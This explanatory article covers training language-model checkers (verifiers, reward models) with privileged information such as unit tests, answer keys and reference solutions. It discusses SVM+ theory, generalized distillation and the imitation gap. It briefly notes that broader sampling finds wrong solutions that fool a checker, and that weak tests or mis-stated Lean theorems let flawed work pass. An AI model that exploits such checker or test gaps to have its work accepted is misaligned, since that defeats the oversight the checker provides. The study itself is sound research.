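# Training checkers with privileged ground truth they will lack at deployment

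## What these checkers are and where the ground truth goes missing

A checker is a language model trained to judge whether another model's work is right. Developers usually train one on work already graded against a dependable source, such as unit tests for code, an answer key for exam questions, or a proof tool for mathematics. They then use the checker where that source is unavailable. How reliable it remains is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on how deployment differs from training.

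In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) built such a checker for software. A coding agent (a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands) tries to resolve a reported issue in a real code repository. It leaves a long record of its actions and a patch, the proposed change to the code. Hu and Chong started from an open collection of 258,000 such records, each with the result of running unit tests on the patch. Unit tests are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected output. After initial training on explanations from a stronger model, the checker read each record, reasoned in writing, and answered yes or no. It earned +1 if it answered yes and the tests had passed, or no and the tests had failed, and −1 otherwise. In use, the checker has only the record. On 43,445 records from issues outside the training set, its answers matched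 the test results 78% of the time.

Now suppose the same coding agent writes a two-page design memo proposing a new way for the software to handle passwords, and we ask the checker to judge it. The checker will answer yes or no as readily as before, but no test suite exists for a memo. Whether the proposal was wise may not become clear for two years, and by then its effects may be hard to separate from everything else that happened to the project. Hu and Chong did not test this, and their 78% is very little evidence of how well the checker would judge memos.

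An *oracle* is a source of reliable verdicts available in training, such as the unit tests here. The *generator* is the model whose work the checker judges, here the coding agent. The checker's *verdict* is its yes-or-no answer or the score behind it, and a *critique* is its written account of what is wrong. An *outcome label* marks a whole piece of work as right or wrong, and Hu and Chong took only this from the tests. A *step label* marks one step of a solution, and a checker that learns from step labels is a *process reward model*. A label is what the checker learns to predict, whereas *privileged information* is extra material about a training example, such as a known correct solution, that is unavailable at deployment. Usage of these terms varies in the literature. Researchers also call the checker a verifier, critic, judge or reward model, and Yegon Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability*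 uses "verifier" for learned models, programs and human graders alike.

### Origin in grade-school arithmetic

The method became well known through *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021). They collected 8,500 grade-school word problems with answers and briefly trained a generator on them. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. They marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict that mark. On new problems, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one with the highest predicted chance of being right. A 6-billion-parameter generator with the second model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter generator without it.

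Several of their side observations have held up. With few training problems, the checker did not help. They attributed this to overfitting, because the model learned the correct answers faster than it learned what correct reasoning looks like. A small checker worked surprisingly well on a large generator's output, and they suspected it relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" rather than thorough checking. Sampling more solutions helped only up to about 400 per problem. Beyond that, accuracy fell because a wider search also finds more wrong solutions that fool the checker.

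### What an oracle certifies

Most oracles only approximate ground truth. Unit tests, for example, check how code behaves only on the inputs somebody thought to include. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of 500 real software issues. The issue concerned how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The new mechanism accepts only text, so a correct patch has to convert the password to text first. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Yu and colleagues then strengthened the tests across the benchmark, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the originals, about one in five. Language models wrote the extra tests, so a few of those rejections may be mistakes, but the Django patches without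 the conversion were wrong.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a code submission to check one specific change, so a patch that solves the problem another way can fail them. Rewarding a checker for agreeing with the tests can teach it both kinds of error.

An answer key can be used to check a solution's final answer, but not its reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning and are still marked correct. The checker does not always repeat this error. In one of their hand-picked examples, it gave a low score to a solution with faulty reasoning and a correct final answer. Judged against the key, that score counts as a mistake, even though the checker was right to reject the reasoning.

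A proof checker is much stricter. Lean, the best known in current AI work, confirms that every inference leading to a formally stated theorem is valid, but the statement itself may not say what was intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks fine but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless, since Lean would not accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that left the statement true but easier to prove than intended would be worse, because Lean would accept a proof that established less than its readers thought.

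The 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 have a related gap. Of 290 results with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers gives Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, as its main result, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Anyone who used Lean's acceptance of the file as an outcome label for the whole paper would be vouching for a theorem the file does not cover.

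### Putting a number on a checker

Suppose a checker reviews ten patches, six good and four bad, and accepts five of the good ones and two of the bad ones. Its *precision*, the share of accepted patches that are good, is 5/7 or 71%. Its *recall*, the share of good patches that it accepts, is 5/6 or 83%. A checker that accepted all ten would have 60% precision and 100% recall without distinguishing good patches from bad at all. Recall on the bad patches, the share of them that the checker rejects, is therefore also worth reporting. It is 2/4 or 50% for the first checker and 0% for the one that accepts everything.

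Hu and Chong's results show this at scale. Before training, their base model recognised 85% of the successful records and 51 of the 14,704 failed ones. After training, it still recognised 85% of the successes but also caught 9,426 of the failures, or 64%, so the whole gain came from recognising failures. Two thirds of the test records were successes, so a checker that approved every record would have scored 66% accuracy. The trained checker's 78% is a real improvement on that, though less impressive than it sounds.

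Many checkers give a score instead of just a verdict. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) divides the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If those are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. *AUC* (area under the curve) measures how well scores separate good items from bad ones without anyone choosing a cut-off. It is the chance that a random good item scores higher than a random bad one. Suppose two good patches score 0.9 and 0.4, and two bad ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The good patch scores higher in three of the four good–bad pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

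In *best-of-K*, the generator makes K attempts at one problem and the checker picks the attempt it scores highest. If the four patches above were attempts at the same issue, the checker would correctly pick the patch it scored 0.9, while a random pick would be correct half the time. The share of problems on which the checker picks a correct attempt measures how well it selects.

These measures can disagree substantially. Shum and colleagues had two checkers that improved best-of-K results by 4.7 and 4.5 points, yet their AUCs differed by 0.095. One was also three times better *calibrated*, meaning that its scores came closer to the real frequencies (of items scored 0.9, about nine in ten should be right). *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a checker with an AUC of 0.59 on SWE-bench whose best-of-8 picks were right 45.6% of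 the time, against 57.9% for random picks. Pooling different problems when computing AUC can produce such a result, because a checker that merely recognises easy problems then gets a respectable AUC, even if it ranks the eight attempts at any one problem badly.

### Three situations that look alike

In a *withheld-oracle test*, the checker works without the oracle on the kind of task it trained on, and the oracle scores it afterwards. Hu and Chong's 78% and the results of Cobbe and colleagues come from such tests. Even this kind of test is demanding. Kim notes in *Rethinking Verifiability* that a competition maths answer is trivial to check with the key, but without the key, checking is almost as hard as solving the problem.

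A *held-out-domain test* scores the checker on a kind of task it did not train on, where an oracle or human labels are still available. Training on code and scoring on mathematics with an answer key would be a clean example. Wang and colleagues came close to this by training checkers mostly on about 150,000 stretches of real work between developers and a coding agent, then having them choose among attempts at SWE-bench issues. Unit tests determined which attempts were right. On the issues where the choice mattered, the best checker picked a right attempt 73.8% of the time. The training and test domains were not fully separate, because 4,238 of the training records came from another benchmark of the same type.

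*No-oracle deployment* is use on tasks where nothing reliable can score the checker, as with the design memo. The most anyone can hope for there is a *proxy outcome*, a noisy sign of success in real use. Wang and colleagues had two: whether the developers merged the agent's code into the project, and how much of that code survived in the final version. They trained checkers on benchmark records alone and compared the scores with these proxies. The AUC was 0.48 for merging and 0.45 for survival, no better than guessing. Part of that could be the proxies' fault, since developers often repair an agent's code before merging it. It can hardly be all of it, because checkers trained on real use reached 0.64 and 0.69 on the same proxies. (Those checkers had trained on the proxies themselves, so some of their lead may be skill at predicting merges and not skill at judging code.)

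A checker that passes a withheld-oracle test may still fail in a new domain, because it may have learned cues that work only in the old one. All of Hu and Chong's records came from one coding model in one agent framework, so a checker could do well on them by learning how that model behaves when it is stuck. The coarse heuristics that Cobbe and colleagues suspected would be cues of this sort. Even a small change of input can affect accuracy. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe one whose accuracy differed by eight points between recorded and computer-generated video of the same tasks. They conclude that an agreement rate holds only for the kind of input it was measured on.

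Moving from held-out domains to deployment without an oracle raises a different problem, selection. Researchers can test a checker only in domains where somebody has trustworthy answers, and those domains tend to have definite questions and mistakes that show up quickly. Design memos have neither. Even if a checker passed in a dozen held-out domains, trusting it on memos would mean extrapolating along the one dimension that none of the tests varied, the availability of trustworthy answers. Passing in varied domains is better evidence than passing in one, but no oracle will later reveal whether the extrapolation failed.

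### Why people want them anyway

Much recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning with automatic rewards. The model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt against tests or an answer key, and training reinforces the attempts that scored well. This method requires tasks that a program can score. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, say that AI systems have advanced rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, with a "growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones.

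Their evidence includes an experiment in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model usage. The agents completed all the engineering without human help. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Two papers is a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and newer models are already out.

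A better checker might not have saved those two papers. The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, and across dozens of rounds no review recommended acceptance. A reviewer that rejects everything would produce the same result, but these reviews also raised many of the specific objections that the human graders made later. The agents had usable critiques but mostly responded by adding caveats. Training a generator against a checker's verdicts is one way to address that weakness. Hu and Chong list it among their next steps, and they want to know whether their checker can supply the reward when there are no test results.

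## The theory of learning using privileged information

Developers who train a checker on graded work often have more than the grades. For a software issue, they may also have the patch that the project's programmers finally accepted, the error trace from each failing test, and the line that contains the mistake. None of this will be available to the checker at deployment. A branch of statistical learning theory that is older than today's language models addresses whether training with such material can still improve the checker.

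Vapnik and Vashist (2009) set out the framework in *A new learning paradigm*. In ordinary supervised learning, the learner receives pairs (x, y), where x describes a case and y is its label, and looks for a rule that predicts y from x. Vapnik and Vashist instead supply triples (x, x*, y) in training, where x* is the privileged information. New cases come with x alone, so the learner still looks for a rule that predicts y from x with as few errors as possible.

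Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of predicting a patient's condition three weeks after an operation. The prediction can use only the information x that doctors have before the operation. For past patients, the hospital also has privileged information x*, such as notes on complications during surgery and on symptoms in the following week or two. They studied such cases because human students need far fewer examples than learning machines do. They attribute this to teachers, who give explanations and comments as well as marking answers.

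### Labels and privileged information

Labels are also missing at deployment, but they are not privileged information in this theory, because every supervised learner has them in training. For a checker of code, x is the agent's record and patch, and y is the test verdict. A reference solution, the trace of a failing test and the location of an error would normally be x*. But if the deployed checker has to point to the faulty line, rather than only accept or reject the patch, the error's location is part of y.

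By this definition, some well-known checkers use no privileged information. Cobbe and colleagues took only the label y from the oracle, as did Hu and Chong after first training their checker on another model's explanations. The theory of privileged information therefore adds nothing to ordinary learning theory in these cases.

A training scheme strictly fits the theory if each example comes with extra information, such as a reference solution, that the learner uses to decide how to treat the example, and the finished checker reads only x. The fit is looser when a model reads the reference solution and writes a critique, and the checker then learns to write the same critique without the solution. The data are still triples, but the critique is now a target the checker must reproduce, and the theorems below concern yes-or-no targets. If the checker still receives the reference solution at deployment,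 the solution is part of x and is not privileged information.

### From the support vector machine to SVM+

Vapnik and Vashist developed the idea for the support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that long predates language models. Suppose each record is a list of d numbers, x, with y = +1 if the patch passed its tests and y = −1 if it failed. The SVM looks for a list of weights w and an offset b, and predicts a pass when the score w·x + b is positive. If some choice of w and b separates the passes from the failures perfectly, the SVM takes the one that leaves the widest gap between them. The gap has width 2/‖w‖, so this means making ½‖w‖² as small as possible subject to

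yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Real data rarely separate so cleanly. The *soft-margin* SVM therefore lets each example fall short by some amount ξᵢ, its *slack*, and charges for it:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

A passing record with a score of 0.3 has a slack of 0.7 because it is on the right side of the boundary but too close to it. A passing record with a score of −0.5 has a slack of 1.5, and the SVM misclassifies it. The constant C sets how heavily the SVM penalizes slack.

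The learner has to work out a slack for every example as well as w and b. Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014), in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, count the unknowns: n + d + 1 of them, from only n examples. Now imagine a helper who already knows the best possible rule and reveals how much slack each training example needs under it. The literature calls this helper an oracle. It is a different thing from a set of unit tests, because it reveals how badly the best rule does on an example and not whether the patch is right, so "slack oracle" is a safer name. With the slacks fixed at the revealed values ξᵢ⁰, the problem shrinks to

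minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ⁰,

which has d + 1 unknowns however many examples there are.

Nobody has a slack oracle. SVM+, the algorithm that Vapnik and Vashist proposed, estimates the slacks from the privileged information instead. It replaces ξᵢ by a *correcting function* of xᵢ*, in the simplest case w*·xᵢ* + b*, and learns both functions together:

minimise ½(‖w‖² + γ‖w*‖²) + C Σ (w*·xᵢ* + b*) over w, b, w* and b*

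subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (w*·xᵢ* + b*)

and w*·xᵢ* + b* ≥ 0, for every i.

The constant γ limits how complex the correcting function can be. If x* is a list of p numbers, the problem has d + p + 2 unknowns, regardless of the amount of training data. After training, the developer discards w* and b* and classifies new records with w and b.

Suppose some good patches failed because a test server timed out. Their records look like those of successful patches, but their labels are −1, and an ordinary SVM will bend its boundary to fit them. If x* indicates whether the trace contains a time-out, SVM+ can learn to assign a large slack to all such examples. Assigning a large slack to a failure that x* does not explain would incur a greater penalty, because SVM+ would also have to raise the slack of every other example with a similar x*, and each increase is penalized.

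### Why knowing the slacks speeds up learning

A learned rule's *excess error* is the amount by which its error rate exceeds that of the best rule of its type. With n training examples, the guaranteed excess error of a soft-margin SVM shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, or to 1/n if the data are separable. If the constants are one, guaranteeing an excess error of 0.01 takes 10,000 examples at the 1/√n rate and 100 at the 1/n rate. Halving the target to 0.005 takes 40,000 and 200. Vapnik and Vashist proved that a learner with a slack oracle gets the 1/n rate even when the data are not separable.

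Vapnik and Izmailov guess that the number of unknowns accounts for the gap. *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) gives a more direct explanation using a simplified learner, which keeps only the rules that do at least as well as the best rule on every training example.

Suppose the best checker of some type is wrong on 20% of records and a rival on 21%. An ordinary learner has to compare their total mistakes. On 100 records it expects 20 and 21, but chance typically moves each count by about 4, so the comparison is nearly useless. On 10,000 records it expects 2,000 and 2,100, and chance moves each by about 40, so the difference begins to show.

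A learner with the slack oracle knows which training records the best checker gets wrong. If another checker's error rate is one percentage point higher, it must be wrong on at least 1% of all records while the best checker is right. The learner can rule it out after seeing one such record. The chance that it has not been ruled out is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 100 records and below 1% after 500.

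In both cases the learner converges to the same checker, which is wrong 20% of the time. The slack oracle speeds up convergence but does not lower this error rate.

### What the fast rate requires

With real privileged information, the learner has to estimate the slacks, which can cancel the whole gain. Vapnik and Izmailov state a bound that includes a term of order (h + h*)/n, where h and h* are the *VC dimensions* of the rules on x and of the correcting functions on x*. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of rules is, as the largest number of examples that the class can divide into accepts and rejects in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is three.

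That term shrinks quickly, but the bound also has a term for the errors that the estimated correcting function predicts. In standard situations, the estimate of that function converges only at the slow rate, √(h*/n). A well-chosen x* can make it converge faster. Vapnik and Izmailov leave the choice of x* to the teacher's skill, and they call it a "guess" that a good enough teacher will succeed.

Pechyony and Vapnik made the conditions more explicit. They studied *privileged empirical risk minimisation* (privileged ERM), a simplified relative of SVM+ that drops the preference for a wide gap, and they proved a 1/n rate for it. Both classes of functions need a finite VC dimension. There must also be a correcting function whose loss equals the best rule's loss on every possible example, so that x* contains enough to say exactly where the best rule on x fails. If no such function exists, the guarantee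 still tightens at the fast rate, but towards a higher error. (There is a further technical condition, and the proof does not extend to SVM+ itself.)

Their worked example shows where the gain comes from. When its free parameter is set to 0.01, the best rule is wrong on 23% of cases and a rival rule on 26%, although the two disagree on about half of all cases. Using only x and y to tell which is better takes a lot of data. The teacher chooses x* so that every correcting function compatible with the rival has a loss of at least 50%, so the learner now has to distinguish 23% from 50%, which is easy. With privileged information, the fast rate applies from 12 examples onwards. The guarantee for ordinary learning improves at the slow rate until about 555 examples and at the fast rate after that, so the difference in rates is temporary even in a problem designed to favour privileged information.

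The example also contains a function of x* that predicts the label perfectly, but it is useless as a correcting function because no rule on x can match it. This matters for checkers because a grader who can see the reference solution might judge nearly every patch correctly, and so find nearly every example easy. The learner needs to know which examples are hard for someone who cannot see the solution.

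Sharmanska and colleagues make a similar assumption in their Margin Transfer method. They train an ordinary SVM on x*, measure its margin on each example, and train a classifier on x to match those margins. They assume that an example that is hard in x* will also be hard in x, which is plausible when x* is a list of an animal's visible attributes and x is its photograph. The converse, that an example that is easy in x* will also be easy in x, is much less plausible when x* is the answer.

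### Rich privileged information is harder to use

Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, found a mistake in this theory. Pechyony and Vapnik had claimed that when a learner combines rules on x with correcting functions on x*, their VC dimensions add. Sharoni and Sabato constructed two classes that each have dimension d but have dimension 3d when combined, rather than the 2d that would follow from the claim.

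Their smallest case has three examples, each marked 1 if it counts as a loss and 0 if it does not. The rules on x can produce the patterns 000, 001, 100 and 110, and those on x* can produce 000, 001, 010 and 101. Each class has dimension one. An example counts as a loss in the combination if it does on either side, and the combinations give all eight patterns (110 with 001 gives 111, for instance), so the joint dimension is three. They also proved a corrected upper limit of about 13.8(d + d* + 1), where d* is the dimension on the privileged side. This is still proportional to d + d*, so in the yes-or-no setting they analysed, the correction should change the constants but not the 1/n rate.

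Their main theorem is more restrictive. They compared the best available error guarantee for privileged ERM with the one for ordinary learning that ignores x*. The privileged guarantee can be better only if d* is at most about 2.25 times d. The theory gives no reason to expect a gain when x* is much richer than x, as with a high-resolution scan in training and a blurry photograph in use, or when some rule on x already fits the training data perfectly. These are worst-case results for one algorithm, and Sharoni and Sabato suggest that privileged information might still help in other ways, such as by making a hard optimisation problem easier to solve.

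This favours giving a checker small, specific pieces of privileged information rather than large ones. In Vapnik and Izmailov's second example, which fits the same pattern, x is a biopsy image and x* is the pathologist's report. An image can show anything, so rules on its pixels have to be flexible, whereas the report uses a narrow vocabulary built around one theory of how cancer develops. Information about whether a trace shows a time-out, or which of five kinds of test failed, is similarly narrow, while a complete reference solution read by a language model is at the opposite extreme.

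The guarantee gives no usable number for a modern checker, even if d* is no larger than d, as may be the case when the same language model reads both x and x*. If the dimension is anything like the model's number of parameters, which runs to billions, then dividing it by Hu and Chong's 258,000 records gives a bound on the error rate far above 100%. The theory does give an idea of what kind of x* to look for.

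### SVM+ as a way of weighting examples

SVM+ also passes on less than its description suggests, because x* only changes how much each training example counts. In *Learning Using Privileged Information* (a different paper with the same main title), Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013) proved that for every SVM+ solution there is a set of weights with which the weighted SVM finds the same rule. The weighted SVM has no x* and weights the slack penalty separately for each example. A reference solution could therefore give the 17th record more weight in training, but it could not convey what was wrong with the patch in that record.

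SVM+ cannot reproduce every weighted SVM solution. Lapin and colleagues give an example with three points at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line, with labels +, − and + and weights 4, 6 and 2. The weighted SVM classifies the first two correctly and misclassifies the third, which has a slack of 4. No choice of privileged features x* makes SVM+ produce this rule, because Lapin and colleagues show that the weighted average loss of an SVM+ solution on the training set must be at least as large as the plain average. Here the weighted average is 2 × 4/12, about 0.67, and the plain average is 4/3, about 1.33.

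Lapin and colleagues prove that SVM+ on balance gives extra weight to the examples it does badly on, whereas Sharmanska and colleagues describe it as concentrating on easy examples and playing down hard ones. An extreme case helps explain the proven result. If x* were identical for all examples, they would all have to share one slack, large enough for the worst example, and training would focus mostly on that example. An informative x* allows more slack for the examples that need it. Hard examples that x* can explain therefore have less influence than in the extreme case, which may be what Sharmanska and colleagues had in mind.

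Vapnik and Izmailov's paper describes another mechanism, which conveys more information. The learner first builds a good rule on x*, picks out the few features that matter most to that rule, and then learns to predict each of them from x. With biopsies, it might learn to estimate from pixels whether a pathologist would report clusters of abnormal cells, and use the estimate as an input to the final rule. A checker could likewise learn to predict from the record which kind of test would fail. Vapnik and Izmailov call this "knowledge transfer", which is a misleading name here because they mean transfer from x* to x within a single task and explicitly exclude transfer to a new problem. *Generalized distillation*, in which a student learns from the probabilities of a teacher that saw x*, has the same aim but is simpler.

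### Do the gains come from the privileged information?

Reported gains from SVM+ are often small. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Simple and Efficient Learning using Privileged Information*, tested it on two collections of images with text as x*. Accuracy rose from 85.41% to 85.79% on one and from 53.74% to 54.30% on the other, or about 11 more correct images out of 2,995 and 21 out of 3,800. They reported each method's best result over a grid of settings. SVM+ has two constants to tune and the SVM has one, so with seven values for each constant, SVM+ had 49 attempts and the SVM had 7. That alone might produce a difference of this size. In the first collection, x* was the Wikipedia text for the image's category, so it followed entirely from the label. The text may contain information about how categories resemble one another, but it adds nothing about the individual image.

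Replication results have also been mixed. One of the original demonstrations of SVM+ predicted whether an artificial time series would be higher five steps later, and used the values just before and after that later step as x*. Vacek (2018), in *Ordering as privileged information*, could not reproduce the published results for either SVM+ or the plain SVM, and suspected that the series had been generated with different settings.

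The most thorough criticism is by Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*. They examined two newer methods, generalized distillation and TRAM, a neural network with one output branch that sees x* in training and another that does not. They began by repeating the simulation that had introduced generalized distillation, in which x* was each example's exact distance from the true boundary:

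| Training examples | Without x* | Distilled from a teacher with x* |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 95% |
| 500 | 92% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 95% |

Provodin and colleagues count the vanishing gap against the method, but it is roughly what the theory predicts, since privileged information is supposed to speed up learning without changing the final accuracy. An improvement from 87% to 95% on 200 examples is worth having. The more serious objection is that x* here was almost a slack oracle, and nobody will have such good privileged information in practice.

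Two of their other findings are harder to dismiss. In an experiment on handwritten digits, distillation had an advantage after 50 passes through the training data, but the advantage disappeared when they trained every model for longer, so the original comparison had used an ordinary model that was not fully trained. When they replaced x* with zeros in TRAM, the network did just as well on a simulated task, so the benefit there came from the network's design. *Exploring some practical issues of SVM+* (Serra-Toro, Traver and Pla, 2014) had already raised a similar doubt about SVM+, using randomly generated features as x*.

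Provodin and colleagues then tried both methods on four real datasets. One task was to predict purchases in an online shop, with clicks and additions to the basket as x*. On a rescaled AUC where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a model given x* as an input scored 73.2, the ordinary model scored 63.1, and the two privileged methods each scored 62.9. The privileged information was plainly informative, but neither method improved on the ordinary model by using it in training. The other three datasets showed no gain either, and on one of them TRAM scored 2.5 points below the ordinary model.

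Most of these datasets are large, with about 90,000 to 900,000 examples in the three with reported sizes, and the models were small networks. The theory predicts the least benefit from privileged information in this setting, so the results do not refute it. They are still relevant to checkers, because unit tests take little computing time and labelled records are plentiful. A developer who can get another 100,000 verdicts with some extra computing time gains little from a faster rate of learning. Privileged information is more likely to help where examples are few and each comes with a careful expert explanation. Anyone who reports a gain from it should also run the version with zeros or random numbers in place of x*.

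### One distribution for training and use

All these theorems assume that the triples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that the cases seen at deployment come from the same distribution with x* and y removed. Checker training does not fully meet even the independence assumption. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and a learner gets much less information from 100 attempts at one problem than from single attempts at 100 problems. The effective n in the bounds is therefore probably closer to the number of problems than to the number of solutions.

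The assumption of a single distribution is the more important one. It roughly holds in a withheld-oracle test, but not when a checker moves from code to design memos. The fast rate depends on eliminating rival rules that make mistakes on training examples, so training never eliminates a rule that makes mistakes only elsewhere. For example, one checker might follow the reasoning behind a patch while another looks for signs that the coding agent was stuck. If the two give the same verdict on every coding record that could turn up, no number of those records will separate them. But they may disagree completely on a memo, which has no record of an agent getting stuck.

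An error trace or a reference solution might lead the learner to choose the checker that follows the reasoning, since it contains some of the reasons why a patch failed. This is a reasonable hope, but no theorem here implies it. Bounds for a changed domain need further assumptions about how the old and new domains are related, and learning faster in the old domain does not provide them.

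## Distillation from a teacher that sees the answer

In SVM+, a reference solution affects only how much a training example counts. *Distillation* can pass on more information. One model, the teacher, assigns a probability to each possible label, and another, the student, learns to reproduce those probabilities. Distillation began as a way to compress a large model into a smaller one with the same input. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues gave the two models different inputs and called the method *generalized distillation* in *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015).

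The teacher first learns to predict the label y from the privileged information x*. It then produces a soft label for each training example,

sᵢ = σ(f_t(xᵢ*)/T),

where f_t gives the teacher's raw scores, σ turns scores into probabilities, and the temperature T makes the probabilities less extreme. At T = 2, for example, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91. The student f_s sees only x and minimises

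(1/n) Σ [(1 − λ) ℓ(yᵢ, σ(f_s(xᵢ))) + λ ℓ(sᵢ, σ(f_s(xᵢ)))].

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the student gives low probability to a label that has high probability in the target. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, and setting λ = 1 trains the student only on the teacher's soft labels. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the sum has the same effect as training on one blended label, (1 − λ)yᵢ + λsᵢ. For a good patch with a soft label of 0.91 and λ = 0.5, the blended label is 0.955.

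Lopez-Paz and colleagues give three conditions under which this should beat ordinary training. First, the teacher's rule must be simple enough to learn from few examples. Second, with unlimited data, the teacher's error plus the student's error in copying the teacher must be smaller than the error the student would have without a teacher. Third, the student must learn from soft labels faster than the slow 1/√n rate. They believe the third condition usually holds, because a soft label carries more information than a hard one, but they do not prove it.

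Their simulations show how much depends on the kind of privileged information. Each used 200 training examples with 50 features and a simple linear classifier:

| What the teacher sees | Student without a teacher | Student with the teacher | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| The features without the noise that the student sees | 68% | 70% | 90% |
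| The three features that matter, the same for every example | 89% | 97% | 98% |
| The three features that matter, different for each example | 55% | 56% | 96% |

The first row is the simulation that Provodin and colleagues later repeated. In the third, the student can learn from the teacher's labels which features to use on later examples. The fourth is closer to the situation of a developer who has the location of the error in each faulty patch, and there the student learned almost nothing from an excellent teacher. No linear rule on x could have solved that task, so a language model might do better. Still, the teacher's accuracy was a poor predictor of how much the student gained.

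### The imitation gap

Copying a teacher can be worse than having no teacher when the teacher depends on information that the student cannot recover. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call this mismatch between teacher and student the *imitation gap* and illustrate it with a game. In the version with four doors, the first door opens with a fixed code, which the student can learn by trial and error, and gives 1 point. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two lose 2 points each, and their order changes every round. The teacher knows the order and always opens the best door. A student that copies the teacher sees doors two, three and four opened equally often, so it picks among them at random and loses 2/3 of a point per round on average. On its own, it could have learned the code and earned 1 point per round.

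Weihs and colleagues prove the general result behind this. If the student is flexible enough and minimises cross-entropy, then in any situation it ends up with the average of the teacher's behaviour over everything the student cannot see:

π_S(o) = E[π_T(s) | the student observes o],

where s is the full situation and π_S and π_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for each action. Reinforcement learning afterwards may not repair the damage. In the door game, the student would first have to unlearn its habit and then hit on the code by chance.

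Privileged teachers can also work very well. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by Cheating*, trained a simulated car in two stages. The teacher saw a map with the exact lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, and learned to drive from about four hours of an autopilot's driving. A student with a single forward-facing camera then learned to steer as the teacher did. It could ask the teacher what to do wherever its own driving took it, including places the autopilot had never been. In a town that neither model had trained in, the student completed every route of a standard benchmark, the first system to do so. (That benchmark did not count collisions as failures, but on a separate count the student also had far fewer of them than earlier systems.)

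In their review of self-distillation, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) attribute the difference to whether the student can reconstruct what the teacher knew. A camera image shows most of what is on the map, but nothing in the door game reveals the order of the doors. A checker can often recover which line contains a bug, because a careful reader could find it, but it can't recover the result of a test that depends on a configuration file it hasn't seen.

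Weihs and colleagues propose a remedy called ADVISOR, which trains an auxiliary model to predict the teacher's actions from the student's observations. The student imitates the teacher where this model predicts well and learns from reward elsewhere. The method could carry over to checkers, since an oracle can reward their verdicts, but Weihs and colleagues tested it only on games and navigation.

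### Seven right attempts out of ten

A checker's verdict can be a probability, and averaging probabilities does less harm than averaging moves in a game, though how much less depends on the training loss. Suppose ten attempts at a problem look identical to the student, and seven are correct. The teacher sees the answer key, so it gives each correct attempt a 0.99 probability of being correct and each incorrect one 0.01. The student has to give all ten the same probability, q.

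The usual measure of how far one distribution is from another is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), which depends on the order of its arguments. *Forward KL* puts the teacher first. Write pᵢ for the teacher's probability on attempt i and p̄ for the average over the ten. The average divergence is then

constant − p̄ log q − (1 − p̄) log(1 − q).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p̄/q = (1 − p̄)/(1 − q), so q = p̄. Here q = 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, almost exactly the true share of right attempts. This is the averaging result of Weihs and colleagues applied to a verdict, because forward KL and cross-entropy differ only by a constant.

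*Reverse KL* puts the student first. Let a be the average of log pᵢ and b the average of log(1 − pᵢ). The average divergence is now

q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q) − qa − (1 − q)b,

and setting its derivative to zero gives log(q/(1 − q)) = a − b, or

q = eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ).

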